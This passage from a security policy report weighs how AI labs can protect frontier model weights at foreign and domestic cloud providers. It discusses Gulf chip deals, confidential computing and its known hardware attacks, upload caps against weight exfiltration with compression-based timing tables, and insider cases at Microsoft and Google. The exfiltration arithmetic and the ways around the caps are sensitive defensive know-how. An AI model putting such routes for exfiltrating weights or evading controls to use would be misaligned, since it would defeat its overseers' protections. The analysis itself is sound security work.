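The US and the UAE announced a partnership in May 2025 that includes a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus and American companies will operate the data centers. The two governments promised stronger identity checks on customers and reserved the computing capacity for US hyperscalers and for approved cloud companies. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) adds that the first data center will meet "robust US security standards," which neither announcement defines, and that a joint working group will monitor progress.

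American operation is a safeguard because it can keep Emirati staff from administering the servers, but it does not stop the UAE from entering a building on its territory or giving orders to the people inside. The promised guarantees also mainly concern diversion, in which chips or computing reach someone the US did not approve. An inspection confirming that every chip was in its rack would not show whether someone had copied the weights.

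The public terms for Saudi Arabia are even less detailed. In November 2025 the US approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called for a clear roadmap for Gulf exports. The private terms may be strict, but a lab cannot rely on them without seeing them.

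The two countries also differ in their ties to China. G42 agreed to give up its Chinese investments as part of a deal with Microsoft, although Egan cites reports that the investments went to another fund that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also chairs. Saudi Arabia has not cut its ties, and Huawei is its main supplier of 5G equipment. A lab choosing a Saudi site should ask whether Huawei equipment carries any of the site's traffic.

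The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a US rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, lets Emirati government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42 receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries can too, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. No GPU cloud from the earlier table is on the list, though any company can apply. The rule sets no standard for protecting weights, so being on the list isn't evidence that a company can guard a model.

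The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027 unless Commerce acts. To stay approved, the two companies must "become U.S. companies" or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define the phrase. If G42 could meet the requirement by registering a new parent company in Delaware, the change would do little to protect a lab's weights, because Sheikh Tahnoon could still control the company and its servers would still be in Abu Dhabi.

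Construction of the campus has continued in the meantime. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* reports that the first Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026 and that the first 500 megawatts of capacity were due to start operating that year.

### Trump's proposed tax on overseas data centers

On November 20, 2026, President Trump announced that American companies building data centers abroad would face "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he first said the government would not allow such projects, then said companies could go ahead but would pay. He also said his administration would block a proposed data center in Finland. He did not explain how the tax would work, which companies would owe it or when it would begin, and he had not yet told his own officials about it. No detailed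 plan appears to have followed by early December.

Trump's stated reason was competition with China. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, quote him as saying that "China will take all of them", and he also wanted the data centers built in the United States. He did not mention stolen weights. The proposal fits poorly with the July rule, which helps some of the largest American companies equip data centers in the UAE. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes the proposal as a new policy risk for $153 billion of planned projects in the region.

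Such a tax would discourage Microsoft from building in Finland but might not affect an American lab that rented servers at Nebius's existing data center there, even though a foreign-owned company would then be holding the lab's weights abroad. A rule about where labs may keep weights would address the risk more directly and leave companies free to build overseas for other work.

### The case for allied sites

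Supporters of building in allied countries argue that the US cannot supply enough computing by itself. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models the returns from a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. In its model, a one-year delay in the US costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the project's lifetime value, and moves the US from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If the American grid runs out of capacity or towns refuse new projects, a Finnish or Canadian site could be the better investment.

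In the model, a typical project took about 34 months in the UK and 42 in Germany, compared with 24 in the US and 22 in the UAE. The UAE loses its lead and falls to sixth if the model assumes a long regional war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want a coalition of democracies so that the US doesn't have to depend on Gulf governments, which they consider less reliable hosts. *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026), published ten days after Trump's announcement, also argues for global partnerships.

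These arguments are mainly about supply, and one of their premises weakens the security case for overseas sites. *The Compute Coalition* encourages countries to host data centers partly on the grounds that a host can inspect them, require local partners and influence how companies use them. A lab trying to keep its weights secret would want the host to give up some of those powers.

Egan cites Pine Gap as a precedent for that kind of bargain. US and Australian staff have run the top-secret facility in the Australian desert under a 1966 treaty. Egan suggests that a similarly remote site, built to US security standards, could hold frontier computing. Pine Gap shows that two close allies can run a very sensitive site together for decades. It is weaker evidence for an ordinary cloud site, such as a warehouse a company rents outside Sydney, which would lack Pine Gap's government protection and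 vetted staff.

A treaty can also limit the host's right to enter. In 2017 Luxembourg agreed to treat a data center holding copies of Estonia's government records much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025 would similarly place some data centers under another country's law. Such promises are only as reliable as the government that makes them. Luxembourg has independent courts, and breaking its promise would be a serious diplomatic event, whereas Saudi Arabia's ruler could withdraw any protection he granted.

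For an American lab worried about China, a well-protected site in Australia or the UK could be a reasonable choice. Either government would still have legal powers over the site, but would be unlikely to use them to give a model to China. The lab would still have to protect the building and its staff against Chinese intelligence, as it would in the United States.

### Keeping the weights and their administrators at home

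A provider can avoid most of these problems by keeping both the weights and everyone who administers them in the lab's home country, while the rest of its business stays international. Suppose Larkfield Compute, the invented provider, runs a lab's cluster in Ohio and opens a commercial cloud in Malaysia. Malaysian officials could search that site and seize every drive without finding the weights or a key. But Larkfield's offices would probably still share several systems:

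- Logins: Companies often use one directory for all their staff. Someone in Malaysia who controls it could add an account to the Ohio administrators' group or reset an administrator's password. Ohio needs its own directory, which nobody abroad can change.
- Software: The same program may manage servers in both countries. In 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden code in updates from the US software company SolarWinds, which about 18,000 customers had installed. Larkfield's American team should review and build its own version, and Ohio's servers should reject any other.
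- Support records: A shared support system may collect crash files, with the memory they contain, from every site. Ohio's files should stay in Ohio.
- Spare parts: A server that has spent a year in Malaysia could return with altered low-level software. Larkfield should not reuse it in the lab's cluster.

Software is the hardest of these to separate. Larkfield may depend on engineers in Malaysia who know the code best, and one of them could insert a flaw that looks like an honest mistake. American reviewers would catch only some of these flaws. The lab can reduce the damage by giving the management software as little access to the weights as possible.

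Separation also takes more people. Companies put engineers in several time zones partly so that someone is always awake to fix faults. A week has 168 hours, so keeping two people on duty at all times takes at least nine people working 40 hours each, or about ten with holidays and illness. The 30-person access list from the earlier example would be enough to keep only three such pairs on duty. A small provider may find this difficult, but the largest cloud companies already run separate regions for government customers.

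The lab can test the separation by having Larkfield disconnect the Ohio site from all its foreign offices for a week. If the American team can replace parts, approve logins and install an urgent security update without help from abroad, the site can probably run independently. If they have to call staff in Malaysia, the lab has found a connection that Larkfield missed. The test would not reveal a flaw already hidden in the software or remove Malaysia's ability to threaten the rest of Larkfield's business. Because of that threat, the contract should require Larkfield to report any foreign demand that affects the Ohio site, and no executive should be able to override the site's access rules alone.

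## Technical limits on what the provider can reach

Even if Larkfield can run its Ohio site without help from abroad, its own technicians and administrators still work on the machines that hold the weights. People who oppose excluding providers with foreign ties have a strong argument that it matters much less who employs these staff or where they come from if they can neither read the weights nor get them out of the building. A lab can use confidential computing to limit reading and a cap on outgoing data to limit removal.

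### How a lab checks a machine it doesn't control

In confidential computing, the lab sends its decryption key only to a machine that has proved what it is running. On current NVIDIA chips, the process has five steps.

1. The chip identifies itself. Each chip contains a secret key fused into it, and it starts only with low-level software that NVIDIA has signed, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). The lab has to trust NVIDIA, the factories that make the chip and everyone who handles it in transit.
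2. The server sets up a protected area. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips rely on an Intel or AMD processor in the same server to run a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the provider's administrators never receive. The lab has to trust Intel or AMD as well.
3. The server proves what it is running. The processor signs a fingerprint of the software it loaded, and the AI chip signs a report of its own. The lab compares both with the versions it approved. This is called remote attestation. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the software is free of flaws, so the lab has to trust whoever wrote and reviewed it.
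4. The lab releases the key. If the reports match, the lab's key server sends the key over an encrypted connection into the confidential virtual machine. The lab has to trust its own employees who run the key server.
5. The server decrypts the weights. The confidential virtual machine decrypts the file, then encrypts it again for the short trip to the AI chip, which decrypts it in protected memory. The chip has to compute with unencrypted numbers, so the lab has to trust everyone who can physically get at the machine.

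If all this works, the lab does not have to trust the provider's remote administrators, because they can see the encrypted data on its way to the chip but cannot read it.

That changes if the provider supplies the software inside the confidential virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, notes that this virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the AI chip and can fully configure the chip. If the provider's standard software included a remote support tool, its engineers could log in and read the weights even though every fingerprint matched. The lab therefore needs to build this software itself. An Anthropic white paper on confidential inference treats the environment where engineers build the protected software as part of the system to secure.

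A lab should also check what a provider means by "customer-held keys". In some cloud services, the customer controls the key, but the provider's system stores it and uses it on the customer's behalf. An administrator who took over that system might be able to use the key too. The five steps protect the weights from the provider only if the key server is somewhere the provider's staff cannot reach. Changes to the server's list of approved software should also fall under the lab's two-person rule.

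### What the protection costs

A lab is more likely to leave confidential computing on if it doesn't slow the chips much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work with the protection on and off, on one server with eight B200 chips. With well-configured software, running a finished model was about 1–3% slower. Training was 10–13% slower because the chips exchange much more data during training and have to encrypt it. On a training run that costs $1 billion, that would add at least $100 million.

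Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, but they also report unfavorable results. Some standard software setups lost 30–40% of their speed, which makes NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* sound optimistic when it promises protection "with a few keystrokes". The tests did not cover connections between servers, so they don't measure how much the protection would slow a training run across thousands of machines.

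The protection also disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow. An engineer under pressure to fix a fault might want to turn the protection off temporarily. The lab's key server should refuse keys to any machine with the protection off, even if this prolongs the outage.

### Flaws an administrator could use

Researchers have found ways around confidential computing that require no physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed one such flaw in April 2026. A malicious cloud operator could use it to read and change a protected virtual machine's memory on AMD servers and forge the reports that customers rely on. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which appears to describe the same flaw, rates its severity at 5.9 out of 10 and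 lists released and planned updates.

An update helps only if the provider installs it. The lab does not have to trust the provider to do this, because it can withhold the key until the server's signed report shows the corrected version. This works for flaws that AMD knows about, but a state attacker may know about others, and an administrator it has recruited would be well placed to use them.

The SL5 Standard identifies two further weaknesses. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's Intel or AMD processor to block access by the rest of the server, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to do this itself. They also warn that an attacker could combine operations that the lab had approved individually into a sequence that leaks data. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, addresses both problems because it doesn't require trust in the main processor and it checks the order of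 operations. But chip makers need years to add such features, and the task force doesn't know whether suitable chips will be available in time.

Despite these weaknesses, confidential computing could greatly reduce the number of people a lab has to worry about. Suppose six of the 30 people on Larkfield's short access list are hardware technicians and the other 24 work remotely. If the protection held against all 24, and the technicians were no riskier than the rest, the expected number of insiders who could reach the weights would fall from 0.018 to 0.0036, or about 1 in 280. A newly discovered flaw like the one in AMD's servers could expose the weights to all 24 again.

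### What a technician could do

The argument against exclusion is weakest on physical access. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built for under $1,000, that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, used the device to extract a secret key from an Intel server that Intel's own checks still rated as fully up to date. They could then forge reports from any machine, and they passed NVIDIA's checks while running work with no protection. They also extracted secret keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD server.

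A lab that received a forged report could send its key to the attacker. To prevent this, the lab can list the individual processors that it knows are in a secure building and refuse all others. That would stop an attacker with a forged machine somewhere else, but not a technician who tampered with a processor on the list. The researchers also controlled the operating system of the servers they attacked, so a technician without a login might need an administrator's help. A provider can make this harder by never giving one person both physical and administrator access.

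The manufacturers do not dispute that the attack works. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that its technology is not designed to stop physical attacks of this type, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix current processors with an update. AMD likewise says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. It gave the same answer about another physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD has made at least one exception, since *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a flaw that also requires physical access.

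A chip maker can reasonably assume that a data center has guards and locked doors. But the provider often hires the guards and the technicians, so a lab that doubts its provider cannot rely on that assumption without trusting the provider anyway. Chuang and colleagues write that customers "must ensure they trust their cloud". If the likely attacker controls the building, confidential computing on today's chips is not a good enough reason to put the weights there.

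Thiergart and colleagues would require AI chips that can detect tampering and erase their secrets in response, with protection for every part that handles unencrypted data. Until such chips exist, a lab has to rely on searches, escorts who understand the work, and server inspections after each repair.

### Inside a weight enclave

The SL5 Standard would make theft harder even for someone who gets past the chip's defenses. It confines each weight enclave to one building and bars enclaves from connecting directly to each other. The enclaves sit inside a larger protected network that has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This larger network can join several buildings through encrypted links, and each link uses encryption devices from two suppliers in case one device has a hidden flaw.

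Only software that the lab has tested and signed can run inside an enclave. Nobody may write and run code there interactively, because they could write a program to copy the weights. Researchers can experiment more freely in the larger network, where they can send questions to a protected model but cannot open its files. Shielded racks block radio signals that might reveal what the machines are doing.

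Engineers at a GPU cloud usually log in remotely to fix servers. Under these rules, an engineer in another country could not do that, because there would be no outside connection. The provider would have to send someone to the building or teach the lab's staff to do the repair. Its programmers abroad could still write software for the site, but the lab would have to test and sign it before anyone carried it in.

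The last defense is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues intend it to work even if nobody notices the theft. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed a similar cap in 2024, because weights are much larger than most of the data that thieves want.

### How long a theft would take

The time needed to send the weights out is their size divided by the rate:

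time = size / rate

A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. At 10 megabits per second, sending it takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days. At 1 megabit per second it takes 185 days. A thief can shorten this by compressing the file first:

time = size / (rate × compression)

| Compression of a two-terabyte model | Cap of 100 megabits per second | Cap of 10 megabits per second | Cap of 1 megabit per second |
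|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 days | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| 4 times smaller | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| 16 times smaller | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 11.6 days |
| 100 times smaller | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours |

The lower rows come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that thieves could make models 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss. A thief can compress a model more than a lab would for everyday use, because the lab needs it to run well immediately, while the thief can repair a damaged copy later with some extra training.

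The evidence for 16-fold compression is fairly good but comes from a small model. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and then retrained it on a tiny fraction of its original data. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at slightly weaker compression, although it received much less retraining. The figure for 100-fold compression depends on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, without a full test of its abilities. Labs also often run models they have already shrunk two to four times. If the two-terabyte file is one of these, a thief would gain less by compressing it further.

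Compression also makes detection less likely because it shortens the theft. If the lab has a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day, the chance that the thief finishes unnoticed is 0.99 raised to the number of days, which is about 16% for 185 days and 89% for 11.6 days. A patient thief may not need compression, since a year of hidden access at 1 megabit per second is enough to take almost four terabytes.

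The lab can respond by lowering the cap to about 62,500 bits per second, which would make the thief wait 185 days despite 16-fold compression. That limit still allows roughly 1,300 English words a second, which should be enough for a team of human researchers but might not be enough for thousands of AI agents writing code. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only final answers and keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside. They have not yet set a number for the cap.

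A popular chatbot needs far more capacity. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users, each receiving about 5,000 words. The text alone would average about 278 megabits per second, enough to transfer a two-terabyte model in 16 hours. A lab could spread the traffic over many sites, but a thief with access to several could take a different part of the model from each. The SL5 network avoids this problem because it has no publicly accessible systems, so it suits a lab's internal research much better than the public services for which labs rent many of their chips.

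Public services have some protection if the lab inspects outgoing traffic, because a thief then has to hide the weights inside ordinary answers. Brown and colleagues consider a thief with 200,000 fake accounts who can use a tenth of each answer for hidden data. Stealing a 3.6-terabyte model through text answers would take about 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the lab had a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, compression would raise the thief's chance of success from 0.2% to 83%. If the service also produced one image per user each day, stealing the compressed weights would take less than four days.

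### How a thief could get around the cap

The cap limits only data sent over cables, so it would not stop a technician from leaving with a drive. Brown and colleagues exclude this case from their calculations, but it is one of the main risks at a GPU cloud. Encrypting the drive is not enough, because one insider could carry it out while another sent out the key. Even under a cap of 1 megabit per second, sending a 256-bit key takes less than a thousandth of a second. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the keys in a part of the chip that the rest of the server cannot read, which makes them much harder to send out.

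A cap also does little to protect small secrets. A 10-megabyte file describing how the lab trains its models could leave in 80 seconds at the same rate. A state that wanted to build a similar model might find such a file almost as useful as the weights.

The cap has to cover every route out of the building, including the separate network that administrators use to restart servers. If the provider's network engineer installs the limiting device, they may know how to run a cable around it. The lab's staff should install it, inspect the cables and regularly try to send out a dummy model.

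If the thief succeeds anyway, the lab may be able to find out where the copy came from. Brown and colleagues hid a code in a model's weights that recorded the place and time of the copy. The code survived some further training, but they did not test it against deliberate removal. A lab that put a different code in each provider's copy could identify the site that leaked, but only if it obtained the stolen weights. It probably never would if a foreign intelligence service were running them in secret.

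### Sabotage and outages

None of these measures stops a provider from switching off the power. A technician can damage the cooling, an administrator can delete encrypted files without being able to read them, and an owner can order the company to stop serving the lab. A host state that seizes the servers also stops the lab's work, even if it never learns what was on them.

A foreign tie could therefore still matter even after the lab had prevented theft. If a lab pays $1 billion a year for a cluster, each day offline wastes about $2.7 million in rent. A lab racing a foreign rival could lose far more from the delay, which gives the rival's government a reason to pressure the provider.

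Confidential computing helps against some forms of sabotage. A chip that accepts only signed software will reject crude attempts to make it give wrong results, and memory protection can detect some changes to data. It helps less against subtler damage, such as a training file altered before it enters the protected network. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding outside data in a separate area for screening, but they admit that current screening cannot reliably catch sophisticated attackers.

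Protecting against theft can also make outages worse. If only one enclave holds the latest weights, one fire or raid can stop all work on them. The SL5 Standard allows several enclaves, but large files can move between them only on encrypted drives, so the lab would have to send backups by courier. Keeping the second enclave with a provider in a different country or under a different owner would protect against a shutdown order, but it would also add another group of people who might reach the weights.

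### What GPU clouds offer now

In June 2026 NVIDIA announced that CoreWeave, IREN, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale were among the cloud companies "adopting" its confidential computing, along with Microsoft. Some of these companies are foreign, so being foreign does not seem to prevent a provider from getting the technology. The announcement does not name Crusoe or Fluidstack. Fluidstack may also run Google's chips for Anthropic, which NVIDIA's features would not protect.

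"Adopting" a feature is a weaker claim than "offering" it, and the announcement doesn't specify when customers can use this one or whether they can get it on shared machines, dedicated clusters or both. A lab would have to get those details from each provider, and what it should ask for depends on the hosting arrangement.

| Hosting arrangement | Who has to set up confidential computing | Main people it protects against | Main people left |
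|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud | The provider, with the lab checking the reports | The provider's administrators and other customers | The provider's technicians |
| Dedicated cluster | The lab, if it controls the operating system; otherwise both | The provider's administrators | The provider's technicians |
| Lab-run cluster in a rented building | The lab | The lab's own administrators | The landlord's staff and the lab's own technicians |

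The technology helps most in a shared cloud, although RAND's separate-room rule would still bar an SL4 lab from using one. In a rented building, it offers little protection against physical attacks by the landlord's staff.

NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin, extends the protection from a single server to a whole rack. The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* reports that systems are shipping to CoreWeave and OpenAI, among others. Vera Rubin uses NVIDIA's own main processors instead of Intel's or AMD's, so the attacks by Chuang and colleagues may not work on it in the same form. That doesn't show it can withstand a skilled technician, and NVIDIA's claim that it is "tamper-proof" needs independent testing.

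A lab cannot yet order a finished weight enclave from any of these companies, because the task force has not settled the cap or found chips that meet all its requirements. But the lab can already ask a provider for a separate building, a capped connection and a site with no remote logins. Before loading its real weights, the lab could load a worthless model of the same size and pay outside experts to try to steal it, giving them the same access that the provider's technicians and administrators would have.

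## How exposed domestic hyperscalers are

A lab that turns down a foreign provider often looks next at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. All three are American, but they have foreign shareholders, overseas engineers and data centers, and many foreign nationals on their US staff.

### The same three ties

The hyperscalers' biggest advantage over Nscale and Nebius is their ownership. Their largest outside shareholders are mostly American fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds a little over 1% of each company, so it has far less power over them than Aker, another Norwegian investor, has over Nscale. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Google's parent, Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each. Brin was born in Moscow and moved to the United States as a child, but US agencies buy Google's cloud services, so they evidently don't treat a founder's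 birthplace as disqualifying. Arkady Volozh's ties to Russia are much more recent than Brin's, which is a better reason to look closely at Nebius than a founder's birthplace.

The hyperscalers are much more like the GPU clouds in their staffing. Microsoft had about 228,000 employees, roughly 103,000 of them outside the United States, according to its 2025 annual report. Amazon designs its AI chips and much of its server security hardware at Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company it bought in 2015 that still has engineers in Israel. The hyperscalers also employ many foreign nationals in the United States. In the first nine months of the 2025 fiscal year, US immigration authorities approved more than 10,000 petitions from Amazon for H-1B skilled-worker visas, more than 5,000 from Microsoft and more than 4,000 from Google. These figures include renewals, and most of these workers probably have no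 access to customers' servers, but a strict nationality rule would affect the hyperscalers at least as much as Nebius.

Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services in mainland China, where local companies run the data centers and customers need separate accounts. A rule against doing any business in China would exclude two of the three hyperscalers. Amazon is also exposed in the Gulf, where drones damaged three of its sites in March 2026.

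### How Microsoft's digital escorts worked

In the best-documented example of a foreign tie at a hyperscaler, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department computer systems for nearly a decade, ProPublica revealed in July 2025. The department's rules bar foreign persons from access to the data on those systems, so Microsoft had US citizens with security clearances, called digital escorts, enter the engineers' commands.

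Engineers in China supported Microsoft's federal cloud through escorts in the United States. After an engineer took on a support request and an escort picked it up, the two met on a video call. The engineer described the job, such as changing a firewall or installing an update, and sent commands, which the escort copied into the cloud. Microsoft could accurately say that the engineer had no direct access, but the engineer still chose the commands that ran there.

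Most escorts could not judge the commands. Insight Global, a contractor, advertised the job from $18 an hour, requiring a Secret clearance but listing technical skills only as preferred. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of sessions a month with Microsoft's staff in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, who had worked on the system at Microsoft, said an escort would have no idea if a program named "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful. He thought, however, that an attacker could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

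Cost was a major reason for the arrangement. Defense officials had suggested that Microsoft hire US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, told ProPublica that this would have made moving to the cloud too expensive for the government. He also argued that other suppliers' software might contain foreign-written code, and said a federal official could not rule this out for IBM's products. His point about software is fair, but a supplier can test a finished program before installing it, while an escort has to approve commands during a call.

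Microsoft also used automated code review, kept logs, and had an employee in the United States check requests through a process called Lockbox. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort system, said these controls left minimal risk. ProPublica found no proof that an engineer had used the arrangement for an attack. However, logs are more useful for investigating a theft than for stopping it, and a lab cannot undo the theft of its weights.

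### What Microsoft and the Pentagon changed

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department systems soon after the story appeared. According to ProPublica, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. The department also sent Microsoft a formal warning, ordered an audit and opened an investigation.

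The rule that followed in September 2025 was narrower than Hegseth's statement. According to ProPublica, it banned suppliers from using staff based in China and made them record maintenance by their foreign engineers. Engineers in other countries could apparently still do this work if the company recorded it. Microsoft would not tell ProPublica whether engineers outside China would take over or whether it would keep using escorts. It confirmed that it had used a similar system in a separate cloud for other federal agencies.

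The Pentagon apparently had not understood the escort arrangement it was buying. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government, but a 2025 security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, said he "probably should have known" about the system. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, had complained to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress in 2024, but the inspector general's office that received the complaint passed it to management and closed the case.

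A lab has much less power over Microsoft than the Pentagon does, so it shouldn't assume that a general promise about "authorized staff" covers everyone who chooses commands for its servers. It needs to know where each of those people works, even if someone else types the commands. The lab should ask this of an American hyperscaler as well as of Larkfield, the invented provider with an office in Malaysia.

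### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google's best-known recent case involved Linwei Ding, a Chinese national working in the United States. Google hired him in 2019 to write software for the GPU clusters in its data centers. Google uses these data centers for its own models and leases part of them to other companies, so his job was similar to an engineer's at a GPU cloud.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied text from the files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described Google's AI chips, its GPU systems, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The charges did not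 accuse him of taking model weights.

Weeks after the uploads began, a Chinese startup offered Ding a job as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own company in Shanghai and told its staff that they only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

Google already had many of the safeguards a lab might ask of a provider. It limited the files each employee could open, monitored transfers out of its network, and restricted network access for employees traveling to China. Its systems could also raise an alarm if someone logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, he had a colleague scan his badge in California so that he would appear to be in the office.

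Google did notice new uploads that Ding made from China that month. Ding told an investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google found the earlier uploads about 19 months after the first one, and only after learning around December 29 that he had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a Chinese startup. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

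In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage counts because the evidence did not prove that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria wrote that the evidence "merely suggested" a plan to make money from that government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

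Ding has appealed. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with the theft (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions don't reverse the acquittal, and they are not evidence that the Chinese government directed Ding.

A ban on foreign nationals would have kept Ding out of the job, so his case gives some support for one. But it would not have stopped Anthony Levandowski, who left Google, became an Uber executive and later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car program. His 18-month sentence, reported in the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, was longer than Ding's.

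Ding's lack of skill is more worrying than his nationality. The judge described his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If Google took 19 months to discover a theft like that, it might never have discovered one by an insider trained by a foreign intelligence service. Weights would be harder to steal by Ding's method, pasting data into a notes app, because they can take up terabytes. Design documents and passwords are much smaller, and a state could use them to plan a larger theft.

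### Intrusions that needed no foreign tie

Foreign intelligence services have also broken into Microsoft without any known help from its staff. In 2023 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

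When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a digital pass signed with a secret key. Storm-0558 obtained a 2016 signing key for consumer accounts. Because of a separate flaw, the email service also accepted passes signed with that key for business and government accounts, so the hackers could forge passes to those accounts too. The State Department discovered the intrusion by checking its logs and alerted Microsoft.

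The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and outside experts, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had been unable to determine how the hackers got the key. An insider could have supplied it, but no public evidence suggests that one did. The board's report did not mention the digital escorts, and two former members told ProPublica they did not recall the board discussing them.

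In November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, used a simpler method. They tried common passwords on many Microsoft accounts and got into an old test account that did not require a second login step. From there they got into the email of senior executives, security staff and legal staff. Microsoft detected them in January 2024. They later used information from the stolen emails to reach some of Microsoft's source code, and US officials warned that they had also taken correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies.

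In July 2025 Microsoft blamed Chinese state hackers for attacks on SharePoint, its document-sharing software. The attacks affected copies that customers ran on their own servers, not Microsoft's cloud. ProPublica later reported that Microsoft used China-based staff to support the software. Their involvement is a reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that they helped the hackers.

None of these intrusions is known to have exposed a frontier model's weights, but they show that a state can get deep inside an American hyperscaler by stealing a key or guessing a password. Microsoft may look worse than smaller providers because it has more valuable customers, more investigators and a stronger duty to disclose attacks. A GPU cloud with no known intrusions might have better security, or it might have failed to detect a breach.

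Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) also judged the wider system for finding and fixing cloud vulnerabilities inadequate for AI, and warned that states are exploiting flaws sooner after they are discovered. Sabotage may not require access to the servers. In October 2026 attackers compromised refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, and WilmerHale warns that attackers could also target data centers' cooling and building-management systems.

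### How hyperscalers separate government work

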